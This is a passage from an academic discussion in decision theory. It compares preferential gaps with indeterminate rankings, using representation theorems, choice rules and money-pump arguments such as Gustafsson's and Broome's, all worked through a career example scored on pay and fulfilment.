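An experimenter could try to detect gaps by asking people, instead of just having them choose, whether they prefer the first option, prefer the second, are indifferent or cannot say. Frequent use of the last answer would show that people don't always find a definite comparison. But we would expect that answer from someone with a gap, someone with an indeterminate ranking and someone who has a preference but doesn't know it.

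Adding small payments would help to rule out indifference. If a participant cannot choose between two options, and still cannot when one comes with an extra dollar, they are unlikely to be indifferent. The experimenter could then raise the payment until the participant states a preference. This would measure the width of the unsettled zone, which runs from 6⅔ to 10 for pay in law. It would not distinguish between the two readings of the weights, because both give the same range.

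A more direct test would ask participants whether it is true that they either prefer one option or are indifferent, even if they can't say which. Someone with an indeterminate ranking should agree, and someone with a gap should not. But people may reject the disjunction because they are unwilling to assert any part of it, just as they say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. Participants could also be wrong about whether they have a preference, if preferences are not luminous (always knowable to the person who has them). The experimenter would therefore need a view about what preference is and how people use "not" in borderline cases before interpreting the answers.

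## What representation theorems need

People's reports may never show whether a hard comparison is a gap in their preferences or part of a vague ranking. Decision theorists still speak freely of an agent's utility function, and they justify this with representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. That theorem assumes that preferences are complete, so it does not cover an agent with a gap. Whether it covers an agent with an indeterminate ranking depends on how we understand the completeness axiom.

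### Where completeness enters the proof

To apply the proof to the careers, let B be a job that scores 10 on both pay and fulfilment, and let W be a job that scores 0 on both. At every weight, B has utility 10 and W has utility 0, so the lottery BpW, which gives B with probability p and W otherwise, has utility 10p. The proof has four steps.

1. Find a best outcome and a worst outcome.
2. For every other outcome X, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X and BpW. Call this number u(X).
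3. In any lottery, replace each outcome with the BpW that matches it, which independence allows. The result is a single lottery between B and W, in which the chance of B is the expected value of u.
4. Of two lotteries between B and W, the agent prefers the one with the greater chance of B. It therefore ranks all lotteries by the expected value of u.

Step 1 needs completeness because otherwise there might be several outcomes to which nothing is preferred, none of them ranked against the others. Step 2 needs it too. *Measure of Morality* (2025) uses continuity to find the matching probability, but continuity is not enough by itself. Let BpW be the lottery that gives the dream job (B) with probability p and W otherwise. We want the p at which BpW exactly matches law (L). As p rises from 0 to 1, the agent goes from preferring L to preferring BpW. Let p* be the point above which it prefers the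 lottery. At p*, the agent can't prefer the lottery, because by continuity that preference would still hold if p were slightly lower. It can't prefer L either, because that preference would still hold if p were slightly higher. If its preferences are complete, it must therefore be indifferent at p*.

Without completeness, the agent may have a gap at p*, and usually has one over a range of probabilities. For the agent who prefers an option only if it comes out better under every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the ranges are as follows.

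| Career | The agent prefers the career when p is at most | The agent prefers BpW when p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| L+ | 0.58 | 0.67 |

These ranges can't replace the missing utilities. L and C have the same range, although the agent is not indifferent between them. The ranges for L and L+ overlap, although the agent prefers L+. The later steps of the proof are sound, but they require the missing utilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a mechanised proof of the theorem in which the final step likewise relies on independence and on earlier claims.

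The ranges are still informative. Karni and Vierø (2022) use similar ranges in *Comparative Incompleteness* to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are. For a lottery over money, they take the lowest sure amount above which the agent prefers the money and subtract the highest sure amount below which it prefers the lottery. The difference is zero if the agent's preferences are complete.

The economists Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet and lotteries with the same payoffs and various chances of winning. Participants could also take an equal mixture of the two. About half took the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. This is consistent with incomplete preferences, although people with indeterminate rankings might hesitate in the same way.

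### Aumann's one-way function

Aumann dropped completeness and looked for a single utility function that respects all of the agent's preferences but may also rank options that the agent does not. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the agent's weak preferences are reflexive (X ≿ X), transitive and satisfy independence. Given a mild continuity condition, there is then a function u such that:

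- if X ≻ Y, the expected value of u is greater for X than for Y;
- if X ∼ Y, the expected values are equal.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) gives the continuity condition that Aumann used. Let XpY be the mixture that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. If XpY is preferred to Z for every p above 0, then Z is not preferred to Y.

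The converse of each conditional is false. The function with weight 0.42 on pay respects all the preferences of the agent with a gap, but it gives C a utility of 6.32 and L a utility of 5.68. The function with weight 0.5 also respects them all, but it gives both careers a utility of 6. Someone who knew only one of these functions could not tell which of its rankings were the agent's preferences.

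Such a function can still guide choice. If X has the highest expected value of u among the available options, the agent prefers none of the others to X, since a preferred option would have a higher value. But many functions satisfy the theorem, and they rank different careers highest.

In 1964 Aumann published a correction to another theorem in the paper. The theorem was false as stated, but it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.

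### A set of utility functions

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to recover all of an agent's preferences, including the gaps, by using a set of functions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates their result. With finitely many outcomes, the axioms are:

- Preorder: weak preference is reflexive and transitive.
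- Independence: the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Continuity: for any lotteries X, Y, Z and V, the set of probabilities p at which XpY ≿ ZpV is closed. That is, if the comparison holds at probabilities that get ever closer to some p, it also holds at p.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a non-empty set U of utility functions such that

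X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o) for every u in U.

McCarthy and colleagues prove results of this kind geometrically. With finitely many outcomes, the idea is as follows.

1. Subtract the probabilities in Y from those in X. The differences add up to zero, and describe a shift of probability from some outcomes to others.
2. By independence, whether X ≿ Y depends only on the direction of the shift, not on its size or on the lottery we start from. Call a shift acceptable if the agent weakly prefers the result.
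3. By transitivity and independence, any two acceptable shifts add up to another acceptable shift. Continuity adds that the limit of acceptable shifts is acceptable. The acceptable shifts therefore form a closed convex cone, with its point at "no change".
4. Suppose X ≿ Y is false. The shift from Y to X then lies outside the cone. By a standard theorem of geometry, we can draw a flat boundary through the point of the cone, with the whole cone on one side and this shift strictly on the other.
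5. The boundary corresponds to a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and so to a utility function. No acceptable shift lowers the expected value of this function, but the shift from Y to X does.
6. Collect one such function for every false comparison. If X ≿ Y is true, X does at least as well on all of them. If it is false, X does worse on at least one.

We can draw the cone for the careers with changes in pay on one axis and changes in fulfilment on the other. A change is acceptable if it lowers utility at neither weight 0.4 nor weight 0.6. To make up for losing 4 points of fulfilment, the agent needs at least 6 extra points of pay, so law must pay 10 to beat the clarinet. If the gain in pay is 2⅔ or less, the reverse change is acceptable. Between those figures, neither the change nor its reverse is acceptable, so the agent has a gap.

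The acceptable changes form a wedge with two straight edges, one for each of those weights. If the agent's preferences were complete, every change or its reverse would be acceptable. The wedge would then widen to fill half the page, with a single straight edge, and one weight would describe it. Completeness therefore reduces the set of functions to one, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

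The set U is also not unique. The utility of any career at a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is a weighted average of its utilities at those two weights, so the functions at 0.4 and 0.6 alone represent the same preferences as the whole range. Leonetti restates the general rule that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set, once we include averages, limits and changes of zero and unit.

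The agent with a gap violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which differs from the one used here. This agent prefers law at pay 10 to C, and C to W. Under their axiom, it should still prefer law at pay 10 to C if we add a small enough chance of W to law. But law's advantage over C shrinks to nothing as the weight approaches 0.4, so any added chance of W puts C ahead at weights close enough to 0.4, and the preference becomes a gap. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of W, for example, C is ahead at weights below about 0.4006.

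The conflict is general. Karni and Vierø cite a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971 about two common continuity conditions. One requires weak preferences to hold in the limit, and the other requires strict preferences to persist under small enough changes. On the usual definition of strict preference, an agent who satisfies both and has at least one strict preference must have complete preferences. Karni and Vierø avoid this result by taking strict preference as basic and defining weak preference differently.

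Leonetti also proves that if we give up transitivity and continuity but keep reflexivity and independence, there is a family of sets of functions such that X ≿ Y if and only if every set in the family contains a function on which X does at least as well as Y. One such agent counts X as at least as preferred as Y when X does at least as well on *some* weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Its preferences are complete, and it is indifferent between L and C and between C and L+, but it prefers L+ to L. Relabelling every gap as indifference therefore makes preferences complete, but indifference is then no longer transitive, and no single utility function represents the result.

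When the agent must also judge how likely things are, the axioms in Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework yield a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* reports that without completeness, they yield only a convex set of functions in which an outcome's utility may depend on the state. At least one function in the set must consist of a probability and a utility that does not depend on the state, but we need a stronger axiom to ensure that such pairs alone can represent the preferences. So the set may contain functions that we could not plausibly regard as sharpenings of what the agent believes and wants.

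### Two places for "definitely"

The multi-utility theorem describes agents with gaps. An agent with an indeterminate ranking can instead satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms on every sharpening. For such an agent, we need to distinguish two claims about completeness:

- Definitely, either L ≿ C or C ≿ L.
- Either definitely L ≿ C, or definitely C ≿ L.

If every sharpening is complete, it is definitely true that either L is weakly preferred to C or C is weakly preferred to L. But neither career is definitely weakly preferred to the other, because L is behind at weight 0.42 and C is behind at 0.58. The completeness axiom does not contain the word "definitely", so accepting it as definitely true requires only the first, weaker claim, which can hold even if nothing settles which career comes out ahead.

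The same distinction applies to utility functions. If each sharpening of "prefers" satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it is definite that some utility function, unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, represents the agent, but no particular function definitely does. For example, the function with weight 0.42 ranks C above L, which is wrong on the sharpening with weight 0.58.

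This conclusion requires more than complete sharpenings. If Dorr and colleagues are right, the logic of "likes more" ensures that "prefers" is complete and transitive on every sharpening. But that logic does not include independence or continuity. An agent who gives fulfilment more weight in safe careers than in risky ones might have a complete ranking that no expected-utility function represents. Anyone who uses the logic of comparison to establish completeness therefore needs a separate argument for independence and continuity.

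Continuity is another case where "definitely" can go in two places. At weight 0.41, law at pay 10 has utility 6.46 and C has utility 6.36, so the agent would still prefer law with a chance of W of up to about 1.5 per cent. At weights closer to 0.4, the largest chance it would accept is smaller but still above zero. So the agent would definitely accept some chance of W, but there is no specific chance of W that it would definitely accept. The axiom is true on every sharpening, whereas the agent with a gap violates it.

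No single utility function is definitely the agent's, but many statements about the agent's utilities are definitely true. With W at 0 and B at 1, the utility of L is definitely between 0.56 and 0.64, and L+ definitely has a higher utility than L. The utilities of L and C always add up to 1.2, because whatever one gains from a change of weight, the other loses. A list of separate ranges for each career would leave out these connections.

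To "assign" such an agent a complete ranking can mean two things. We may claim only that it has one, which is definitely true, or we may say which one it has, perhaps by choosing the weight 0.5 as a convenient midpoint. That choice is admissible but not definitely correct. If the agent instead has a gap, both kinds of assignment are mistaken because it has no complete ranking. The midpoint function also wrongly represents it as indifferent between L and C.

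An economist may therefore begin an argument about the indeterminate agent with "Let u be its utility function", as long as the conclusion holds for every admissible u. The economist can conclude that L+ is worth more than L, but not that L and C are equally valuable, because the second claim follows only if we choose the weight 0.5.

### Gaps and intersections

The multi-utility theorem describes gaps with a set of functions, and supervaluationism describes vagueness with a set of sharpenings. The mathematics does not show which description is right, because any incomplete ranking of the ordinary kind is also the set of comparisons that a group of complete rankings have in common.

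For finitely many options, we can show this by filling the gaps one at a time. Suppose the agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive and have a gap between X and Y.

1. Add X ≻ Y. To keep the ranking transitive, also rank every A above every B where A ≿ X and Y ≿ B.
2. This never contradicts an existing preference. If B ≿ A already held, we would have Y ≿ B, B ≿ A and A ≿ X, so Y ≿ X, and there would have been no gap.
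3. Repeat until no gaps remain. The result is a complete ranking that keeps all the original preferences.
4. We could equally have started by adding Y ≻ X. So for every gap, some complete extensions rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

The only comparisons that hold on every complete extension are therefore the ones we started with. Among L, L+ and C, the agent with a gap has just one strict preference, L+ ≻ L. Five complete rankings preserve it: C can go at the top, tie with L+, go between L+ and L, tie with L, or go at the bottom. Each is the ranking at some weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and C ties with L+ at 8/17.

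We can read a list of the weak preferences that hold either as all of an agent's preferences or as the definite part of a vague ranking. On the first reading, the comparisons missing from the list are false, so the agent has gaps in its preferences. On the second, the ranking is indeterminate, and some of the missing comparisons are neither definitely true nor definitely false. Piggins and Salles noted the same ambiguity in Sen's work on inequality.

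To extend this result to expected utility, we need the complete rankings to satisfy independence and continuity as well. The construction above doesn't ensure this, since it may rank one pair of careers as if pay mattered more and another pair as if fulfilment did. McCarthy and colleagues show that suitable rankings exist whenever the incomplete preferences satisfy independence and the closed form of continuity, and there are at most countably many outcomes. They also show that in these cases we can choose rankings that all preserve the agent's strict preferences.

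A set of functions can represent an agent's weak preferences correctly even if one of the functions ties two options that the agent strictly ranks. At weight 0.4, for example, law at pay 10 ties with C, although the agent prefers law. If that weight counted as a sharpening, the preference for law would not be definite. We can remove such ties by blending each function with a small amount of one that has none, such as the function with weight 0.5. Blends with ever smaller amounts form a set that represents the same weak preferences and preserves every strict one.

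With uncountably many outcomes, the result can fail. Leonetti gives examples of preferences that satisfy independence and a form of continuity but have no multi-utility representation, as do McCarthy and colleagues. They also give an example that has a representation, but in which no utility function preserves all the strict preferences. To guarantee a representation in the uncountable case, they add an axiom they call countable domination. It requires a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list.

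There are uncountably many law careers, since pay varies continuously, but the preferences over them still satisfy countable domination. The step from W to B is enough, because no other improvement among the careers is more than twice as large at any weight. We also constructed these preferences from a range of weights, so we already know that they have a representation.

Even where a representation exists, we cannot work out the sharpenings from the definite preferences alone. An agent whose weight on pay is either 0.4 or 0.6 has the same definite weak preferences as one whose weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. But the first agent is definitely not indifferent between L and C, while it is indeterminate whether the second is indifferent. We therefore need more information about an agent than a list of incomplete preferences before we can treat that list as the definite part of a vague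 ranking.

### Two rules of choice

Suppose the agent can choose L, C or a third career, M, which scores 5.9 on both pay and fulfilment. M therefore has utility 5.9 at every weight.

| Weight on pay (w) | L | C | M | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5.68 | 6.32 | 5.90 | C |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.90 | L and C |
| 0.58 | 6.32 | 5.68 | 5.90 | L |

M beats L when the weight is below 0.475, and beats C when it is above 0.525. It never beats both. Two rules that agree about many choices disagree about M:

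- **Undominated:** choose any option that is not definitely worse than some alternative.
- **Best on some:** choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening.

For an agent with gaps, "definitely worse" means that the agent prefers the alternative, and the functions in the representing set take the place of sharpenings. Any option that passes the Best on some test also passes Undominated, because nothing is definitely better than an option that is best on some sharpening. M passes only Undominated, because neither L nor C is definitely better than M, but M is not best on any sharpening.

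Decision theorists usually start from a simpler rule that forbids choosing an option if you prefer another available one. For an agent with a gap, this rule is the same as Undominated and permits M, because the agent prefers neither L nor C to M.

The same simple rule forbids M for an agent with an indeterminate ranking. On every sharpening, the agent prefers L or C to M, so there is definitely an available option that it prefers. Choosing M therefore breaks the rule on every sharpening, even though no particular option is definitely preferred to M. Choosing L breaks it only on weights below 0.5 and choosing C only on weights above 0.5, so neither choice is definitely a mistake. An agent with an indeterminate ranking that avoids only definite mistakes will follow Best on some sharpening.

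The two readings therefore differ on which of three options an agent may choose, even though the agent's choices between any two of them may fit both readings. If someone chose M after careful thought, that would be some evidence of a gap, but it would be weak, because people make mistakes and may care about things the scores leave out, such as a balance between pay and fulfilment.

The disagreement also depends on the agent being unable to toss a fair coin between L and C. The toss has expected utility 6 at every weight, compared with 5.9 for M, so if it is available, it is definitely better than M and both rules exclude M. More generally, if an option isn't best at any weight in a range that includes its end points, some lottery over the alternatives beats it at every weight in that range. Lederman, who rejects independence for incomplete preferences, would deny that an agent with such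 preferences must prefer the toss.

A believer in gaps could adopt Best on some as an extra requirement, on the grounds that M would lose whatever weight the agent settled on for pay. But then what the agent may choose depends on more than its preferences. Consider N, a career with pay and fulfilment both 6.1. N is best when the weight is between 0.475 and 0.525, but it loses to C at 0.4 and to L at 0.6, each of which scores 6.4 there. So Best on some permits N if we represent the agent by the whole range of weights, and forbids it if we use only the two weights at the ends, although both sets represent the same preferences.

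Someone who believes in gaps could avoid this by always using the largest set that represents the preferences, but would need to explain why weights that make no difference to what the agent prefers should affect what it may choose. If the ranking is indeterminate, this is easy to explain, because the sharpenings are the admissible ways of making the agent's preferences precise. Whether 0.5 is one of them depends on the agent and the meaning of "prefers", not on which set is more convenient.

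### Vagueness in the set itself

A range of weights on pay from 0.4 to 0.6 has exact end points, although many people find a set of utility functions more realistic than a single function because they doubt that anyone gives pay a weight of exactly 0.5. If this range represents the agent's gaps, the agent prefers law to the clarinet at pay 10 and has no preference at 9.99. We could not find one probability of B at which L and BpW were equally preferred, but now we need two exact probabilities, 0.56 and 0.64, as the boundaries of the gap.

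Dorr and colleagues raise this problem for belief. A credence is a number that measures how confident someone is in a claim. Philosophers who think people rarely have exact credences often assign each person a set of credence functions instead, which Bas van Fraassen called a representor. Dorr and colleagues object that if the only trouble with a single credence is that it is vague which number applies, a representor doesn't help, because it is just as vague which set applies. The same objection applies to a set of utility functions introduced only to avoid an unrealistically exact weight.

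A believer in gaps can reply that the set has a different purpose, which is to describe an agent who lacks some preferences. A single function could not do that, however vague we allowed it to be. Dorr and colleagues recognise that many writers on credence hold the corresponding view, denying that people have a single credence. On this reply, it may also be vague where the gaps begin and end. Each sharpening is then a whole set of functions, and although it is definite that some set represents the agent, there is no particular set that definitely does. Broome's collapsing principle would rule out gaps with vague edges, but a believer in gaps can reject the principle because of the counterexamples to it.

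Someone who thinks the ranking is indeterminate can reply that the range of weights is meant as a way of working out what is true when we apply the vague word "prefers", not as an exact description of the agent's mind. The word "admissible" is vague too, so it may be vague whether 0.401 is an admissible weight, and therefore whether the agent definitely prefers law at pay 9.99. But completeness holds wherever the limits of the range lie, because each single weight gives a complete ranking. The reply would fail only if it were also vague whether some admissible sharpenings had gaps, a possibility that Broome could not rule out on logical grounds.

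Dorr and colleagues also argue that, on the popular view that vagueness is a feature of language, saying it is vague what someone's credence is tells us mostly about our word "credence". We could give the word a more exact use without changing the person. If the same holds of "prefers", we could stipulate a use on which the agent definitely weighs pay at 0.5, and its ranking would no longer be indeterminate in the new sense. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to describe a special state of mind by calling an agent's preferences indeterminate. But we would learn nothing new about the agent from the stipulation, and would have no better reason to expect it to choose law.

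A modeller's more practical reply is that a range with exact ends is an idealisation, but its errors lie near the ends, where a small change in the weights could matter. A single weight of 0.5 gives a misleading answer to the central question of whether the agent prefers L, prefers C or is indifferent. Many conclusions also don't depend on exactly where the range ends. M passes Undominated as long as the range extends below 0.475 and above 0.525. At any weight from 0 to 1, either L or C has a utility of at least 6, so Best on some excludes M wherever the range ends.

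## Money pumps against preferential gaps

An agent with either preferential gaps or an indeterminate ranking prefers L+ to L, so it will not take L if it can choose among L+, L and C in one decision. But it may still end up with L if it is offered the careers in pairs, one decision after another. Some philosophers argue that preferential gaps are irrational because they leave an agent open to such losses.

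Their arguments use money pumps, series of choices in which an agent who follows its preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. In the original example, which Gustafsson retells from a 1955 paper, a candidate for a university post prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. For a $20 bribe, the dean will exchange the candidate's contract for one the candidate prefers. After three exchanges, the candidate has contract A again and has lost $60.

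Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance which offers are coming, because anyone can lose money to someone better informed. An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction, which means working out what it would choose at the end of the series and taking this into account when it makes earlier choices.

### The single-souring pump

Suppose the agent has been promised L+ and knows that it will face the following choices, or nodes.

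- **Node 1:** keep L+, which ends the series, or give it up for C and go on to node 2.
- **Node 2:** keep C, or give it up for L.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and cites Chang for it. L is a souring of L+, so an agent who makes both exchanges has given up half a point of pay for nothing.

The pump works only if the gap between L+ and C survives when we sour L+. Gustafsson's stipulation about gaps ensures only that a gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options, which might be C. He therefore adds the premise that, in rational preferences, a gap that survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. He argues that a gap reflects perplexity about how two options compare, and that if the perplexity is great enough to persist after a small loss on one side, it should also persist after a small loss on the other.

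The two careers satisfy this premise. If we lower the clarinettist's pay from 4 to 3.5, L+ is better only at weights above 4/9 (about 0.44), so the gap remains. A possible exception is someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, because there seems to be no slightly worse version of never existing. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from a decision the agent might face.

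At node 2, the agent has a gap between C and L, so neither choice is irrational. So at node 1 it can't use backward induction to predict which career it will end up with. Since it doesn't prefer L+ to C, going on to node 2 doesn't seem irrational either. The agent may then make both exchanges and end up with L.

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the scheme at every step. This one is not forcing, because the agent's preferences allow it to keep C at node 2. If it does, the exploiter has only swapped one career for another, with no profit to himself and no loss to the agent.

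### From a bad sequence to a bad choice

Gustafsson takes it to be a requirement of rationality that an agent not pay for what it could have kept for free. An agent who makes both exchanges violates this requirement. To connect the sequence with the individual choices, he adds the Principle of Rational Decomposition:

If an agent whose credences and preferences are not irrational makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, at least one of those choices is irrational.

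He argues that we can only make choices one at a time. If every choice in a sequence were acceptable when the agent made it, a ban on the sequence could never guide the agent away from completing it. If the ban instead applies at the last step, when the agent is about to complete the sequence, then the last choice is irrational, as the principle requires.

Rabinowicz proposes as a counterexample an agent undecided between two rankings, one that puts C above both law careers, L+ and L, and one that puts both law careers above C. The first exchange is right on one ranking and the second is right on the other, so neither seems forbidden, although the sequence is wrong on both. Gustafsson objects that this assesses each exchange as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. Rabinowicz then suggests adding that the agent is wrongly confident that it will keep C. Gustafsson repeats the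 earlier argument that banning only the sequence gives the agent no guidance at any moment.

If one of the two choices must be irrational, Gustafsson thinks it has to be giving up L+. He accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. At node 2, L+ is out of reach, and the agent doesn't prefer C to L. Also, an agent who ends up with L should regret having turned down L+, but has no reason to regret having turned down C.

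He then argues that the rationality of a choice can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it actually does later. So if giving up L+ is irrational when the agent goes on to take L, it is also irrational when the agent goes on to keep C. This leads to a principle he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, which here forbids the agent to give up L+ for a later choice between L and something it does not prefer to L.

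An agent who obeys this principle keeps L+, so the pump fails. But the principle applies even to an agent who is certain that it will keep C, perhaps because it always settles such cases by the same tie-breaking rule. Gustafsson acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and replies that he assumes nothing about the agent's credences. A defender of gaps could answer that if such an agent unexpectedly took L, its prediction would have been reasonable but false, and none of its choices need have been irrational.

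The principle also requires more than the agent's preferences over risky prospects do. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to pick L or C at node 2. The utilities of L and C add up to 12 at every weight, so going on has an expected utility of 6. L+ has a utility of 4 + 4.5w, which is less than 6 when w is below 4/9. The agent therefore has a gap between keeping L+ and going on, yet the principle requires it to keep L+.

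### The pump that forces payment

Precaution does not help in every case. In a pump that Gustafsson takes from the economist Peter Hammond, the agent first decides whether to choose between L and C or between L+ and C−, a version of the clarinet career with pay 3.5. On the first path it may end up with L when it could have had L+, and on the second it may end up with C− when it could have had C. Neither path is safe, but the agent is still not forced to lose anything.

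Gustafsson's final pump, the Precaution Money Pump, exploits the agent's caution. It also uses L−, a law career with pay 7.5. The agent starts with L+ and has a preferential gap between each law career and each clarinet career that the argument compares.

| Node | If the agent accepts, it ends with | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | It goes to node 2 |
| 2 | L− | It goes to node 3 |
| 3 | C | It goes to node 4 |
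| 4 | C− | It keeps L+ |

Working backwards, Gustafsson reasons as follows.

1. At node 4, the agent has a gap between L+ and C−, so it may choose either.
2. At node 3, refusing C may lead to C−, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to C. So it accepts C.
3. At node 2, the choice is in effect between L− and C. The agent has a gap there and may choose either.
4. At node 1, refusing L may lead to L−, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to L. So it accepts L.

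The agent ends up with L, although it could have kept L+ by refusing every offer. If Gustafsson's principles are correct, it had no rational alternative this time. Gustafsson also shows that the argument does not depend on how the agent would behave after an irrational choice. If small differences in money leave the gaps in place, we can add further rounds before these four, so that the agent pays a large sum at the start.

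Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, and he argues that a limited mind can meet this requirement. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A calculator has a procedure for adding any pair of numbers without storing every sum, and an agent can have complete preferences in the same way.

### The same exchanges under an indeterminate ranking

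If the agent has an indeterminate ranking instead of preferential gaps, each weight determines whether an exchange is a mistake. The table below shows the change in utility from each exchange in the single-souring pump.

| Weight on pay (w) | L+ for C | C for L | Both exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | +0.43 | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.58 | −0.93 | +0.64 | −0.29 |

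Taken by itself, giving up L+ for C is a mistake when w is above 8/17 (about 0.47), and giving up C for L is a mistake when w is below 0.5. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one exchange is a mistake on every sharpening, and both are mistakes when w is between 8/17 and 0.5.

An agent who makes both exchanges has therefore definitely made a mistake, although neither exchange is definitely the mistaken one. This satisfies the Principle of Rational Decomposition, which requires only that at least one of the choices be irrational. But it doesn't satisfy the motivation for the principle, because the agent still has no definite guidance at either node.

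The argument that an agent with gaps can be forced to pay fails here. At node 3 of the Precaution Money Pump, it requires that the agent not prefer L+ to C−, which is true only when the weight w is at most 4/9. At node 1, it requires that the agent not prefer C to L−, which is true only when w is at least 8/15 (about 0.53). No weight meets both conditions. An agent who expected to use a single weight throughout would refuse L at node 1, and would end up with C if the weight were below 8/17 and with L+ if it were higher.

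### Sartre's student

Broome uses a similar pair of choices to argue that vagueness gives a better explanation than gaps do of what we ought to do. He adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother, who badly needs him, or leave for Britain to join the Free French. Suppose that on Monday the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he chooses to stay. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he chooses to leave by a more dangerous one. He now faces a dangerous journey when he could have had a safer one, which was definitely better. Staying corresponds to C, the safe route to L+ and the dangerous route to L.

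Broome assumes that the student's choice depends only on which option is better, once we count values such as filial duty. The student then ought to choose one of two options if and only if it is better than the other. If staying is in a gap with each route, both of his choices are definitely permissible. Broome considers three ways a believer in gaps might explain what went wrong.

- **Intentions.** Broome once thought that nothing had gone wrong, but that people's intentions tend to persist, so a student who decided to stay would probably not leave the next day. He later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. This gives only weak protection, because the student may think again and change his mind.
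- **Commitments.** Chang holds that we can create reasons by committing ourselves to something. If the student commits himself to his mother on Monday, staying becomes more valuable, and it may be wrong to leave on Tuesday. But Chang allows that people can also drift into a choice without a commitment. Even after he has made all his commitments, the student's options may still be in a gap.
- **Acyclic preferences.** Rabinowicz holds that the student may prefer staying to either route, or either route to staying, but may not have cyclic preferences. Since he must prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, he may not also prefer staying to the safe route and the dangerous route to staying.

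Broome asks why cyclic preferences should be impermissible. Saying that they lead to outcomes like the student's does not explain what is wrong with such outcomes. Rabinowicz also suggests that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, which would make cyclic preferences impossible. But then the student either accidentally chose against his preferences or changed them overnight, and Broome thinks he was free to change them. Broome allows that there may be a better explanation of why permissible preferences are acyclic.

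With soft indeterminacy, the explanation is the same as in the careers case. On every sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely made an impermissible choice, although it may be indeterminate which choice that was.

This explanation works only if no sharpening has gaps, which Broome could not establish on logical grounds. Suppose one sharpening counts a career as better than another only if it wins at every weight from 0.46 to 0.51. L+ is then not better than C, because C wins at 0.46, and C is not better than L, because L wins at 0.51. Neither exchange is a mistake on that sharpening, so it is no longer definite that the agent has made a mistake.

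Broome adds that vagueness makes permissibility a matter of degree. Staying is better than the dangerous route on every sharpening on which it is better than the safe route, and on some others too. The student should therefore be more inclined to stay on Tuesday than he was on Monday, which seems right. Broome also says that most of the wrong may lie in one of the two choices. His rule for comparing degrees does not support this in the careers case. The weights on which it is right to give up L+ for C don't overlap with those on which it is right to give up C for L, so the rule doesn't rank the two exchanges.

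### Whether the second choice becomes forbidden

If the student turns down the safe route and then takes the dangerous one, he will definitely have done something impermissible. Elson, in unpublished work that Broome discusses, concludes that a student who has turned down the safe route ought not to take the dangerous one.

1. The student ought to bring it about that, if he stays on Monday, he does not take the dangerous route on Tuesday.
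2. He has stayed on Monday, and can no longer change this.
3. So on Tuesday, he ought not to take the dangerous route.

Broome accepts the first step for the sake of argument, and accepts the rule of inference that leads to the third. But he thinks the first step may stop being true once Monday's choice is in the past. He asks us to suppose that both routes are definitely better than staying. The first step would seem just as plausible as before. But if the student wrongly stays on Monday, the same reasoning implies that he ought not to leave on Tuesday, even though he ought to leave and make the best of his mistake.

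The same may be true, though less clearly, in the original case. If the safe route was almost definitely better than staying, the student may regret having stayed and see the dangerous route as a way to reverse his decision at a loss. Broome finds nothing wrong with this. The counterexample is convincing, and it means vagueness alone does not give the student a reason on Tuesday to avoid the loss.

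An agent with an indeterminate ranking can still be exploited if it does no more than avoid definite mistakes. Foresight protects it only if it can predict its own choice well enough. If it knew at node 1 that it would later take L, giving up L+ would definitely be a mistake. But if it thinks the chance of taking L is less than three-quarters, going on to node 2 has the higher expected utility on some permitted weights close to 0.4, so giving up L+ is not definitely a mistake. Giving up C for L at node 2 is not definitely a mistake either.

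The agent may therefore behave exactly as it would with gaps. To be safe from money pumps, it needs to do something more, such as settle on one weight and keep to it. With a weight of 0.42 it would take C and keep it, and with a weight of 0.58 it would keep L+.

### A policy about options already turned down

An agent with gaps can also protect itself from money pumps by never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. After giving up L+ for C, it refuses to give up C for L, because it prefers L+ to L. This refusal does not go against its preferences, since it has no preference between C and L.

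The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that reaches node 4 has already turned down C, so it won't accept C− and keeps L+. It can therefore refuse C at node 3 without risk. At node 2 it will refuse L− because it has already turned down L. So if it refuses L at node 1, it will end up with either C or L+, neither of which is worse than L.

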